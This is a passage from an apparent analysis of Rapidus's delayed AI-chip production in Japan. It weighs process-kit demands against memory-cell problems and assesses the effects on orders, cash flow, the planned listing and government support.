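The company's explanation is believable, though incomplete. Designers of AI chips are competing hard, and a kit that looked good enough in 2025 may not be good enough for a chip that goes on sale in 2029. Nikkei reported that the high-performance kit needed major improvements, which were slow because its circuits are more complex. Releasing kits in phases is also normal in the industry. TSMC prepares different kits for different uses and starts with the easier products, according to a Nikkei report relayed by 环球网.

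But rising requirements do not explain dust in the clean room, a poor yield or missing memory. Nikkei itself reported that, apart from the kit, Rapidus was struggling with the technology for stable mass production and that improvements in its memory cells were clearly behind schedule. That is milder than Bloomberg's claim that there were no working cells, but both reports describe a problem with the memory cells.

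The two explanations also overlap. AI processors need a great deal of fast memory that works at low voltage, which leaves less room for variation between transistors. Customers who ask for better performance are therefore partly asking for better memory. A foundry with weak memory would find this especially hard to provide, so it would make sense to start with simpler chips. Either explanation would lead one to expect the phased schedule, and most likely both the customers and the process caused the delay.

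The cause of the delay matters because standard chips also need SRAM. If customers' demands are the only problem, Rapidus can solve it by making AI chips later. If the memory is still unreliable, the standard chips due by March 2028 are also at risk, because the delay gives Rapidus more time only for AI chips. Rapidus can ease the problem by giving standard chips less memory or running them at a higher voltage, but the chips would then do less or use more power.

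Satoshi Oyama, a chip analyst who heads the consultancy Grossberg, told Nikkei that the delay mattered less than whether Rapidus could eventually mass-produce chips at a yield that satisfied its customers. That seems right, because a foundry can recover from starting a year late but will lose customers if it cannot supply enough working chips.

### Orders, cash flow and the listing

Rapidus has postponed the chips most likely to bring large orders. In July, no customer had committed to buying in volume, and the new schedule gives AI companies another reason to delay ordering. TSMC reached stable production of 2nm chips for Apple in the summer of 2026, according to 环球网. Based on the dates estimated above, Rapidus would start making AI chips at least two years after that.

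Potential customers planning AI chips for 2030 could still wait, since they lose little if the kit arrives in 2028 and may prefer a better kit to an early one. Those that need chips in 2028 will have to go to another foundry, and moving their designs to Rapidus afterwards would be expensive.

Chips for cars and robots are easier to start with because they tend to be smaller than data-centre processors. However, carmakers test chips for a long time before putting them in a vehicle, because a failure on the road is dangerous and a recall is expensive, so car chips may bring in little money at first. Robot makers may decide faster but will probably order fewer chips.

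Analysts disagreed about Rapidus's main weakness even before the December announcement. Kazuyoshi Saito of IwaiCosmo Securities stressed how hard it is to run a factory continuously with a steady yield, while Nori Chiou of White Oak Capital thought the main problem was finding enough orders to fill it, according to AiSeek. Rapidus has partnered with 17 companies connected with chip design, including Synopsys and the Indian firm Infosys, and hopes they will bring in customers. The delay makes both problems worse, because a factory with few orders processes fewer wafers to learn from.

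The effect on income could be large. If Rapidus spent a year at its planned starting output of 6,000 wafers a month instead of the 25,000 it hopes to reach, it would make 228,000 fewer wafers. At a hypothetical price of 3 million yen each, it would lose 684 billion yen in sales. It would save on materials and could postpone buying some machines, but it would still have to pay most of its costs for staff, maintenance and loan interest.

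Rapidus still aims for positive operating cash flow in fiscal 2029, which ends in March 2030. If AI chips enter production in August 2028, it will have more than a year and a half to sell them before the fiscal year ends. If production starts in February 2030, it will earn almost nothing from them that year. Rapidus can meet the target only if production starts near the early end of this range, or if chips for cars and robots sell much better than expected.

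A delay in cash flow would probably also delay the listing. If both slip by a year, the listing moves to fiscal 2032, and the state and the 32 private companies would have to wait longer to sell their shares on the stock market. Rapidus could list before it makes a profit, as many young technology companies do, but investors would then pay less for its shares or want firm orders.

### The government's response

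METI rejected the November reports. Asked about them on 13 November, Akazawa cited the expert review from September, and FACTA summed up the minister's position as "according to the original plan". Rapidus announced the delay on 3 December.

The experts' favourable review deserves some weight because they reported after the summer deadline for working memory. If Rapidus had missed that deadline, they did not consider the miss decisive. But experts can find that research is progressing even when one important part is months late, so their review does not refute the anonymous sources, and it did not prevent the delay.

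The government has shown no sign of withdrawing. When it chose Rapidus in November 2025, Akazawa said the project "must succeed for the national interest", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). In October 2026 the minister said the government was prepared to keep supporting Rapidus until it could finance itself. The government also plans to concentrate investment in AI, chips and other strategic industries for five years from April 2027, so it would be awkward to cut off its best-known chip project just before then.

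环球网 reported that METI is now planning 550 billion yen of state guarantees through IPA. That would cover a little over a quarter of the 2 trillion yen Rapidus hopes to borrow, so the company would need more guarantees later or banks willing to carry more of the risk. If Rapidus defaulted, the state could owe lenders up to 550 billion yen, more than twice what it has paid for its Rapidus shares.

The delay does not by itself let IPA convert its non-voting shares and take control. METI can still put conditions on new funding, and its next chance to do so is the 150 billion yen share purchase in the coming budget, which it requested before the memory reports and the delay.
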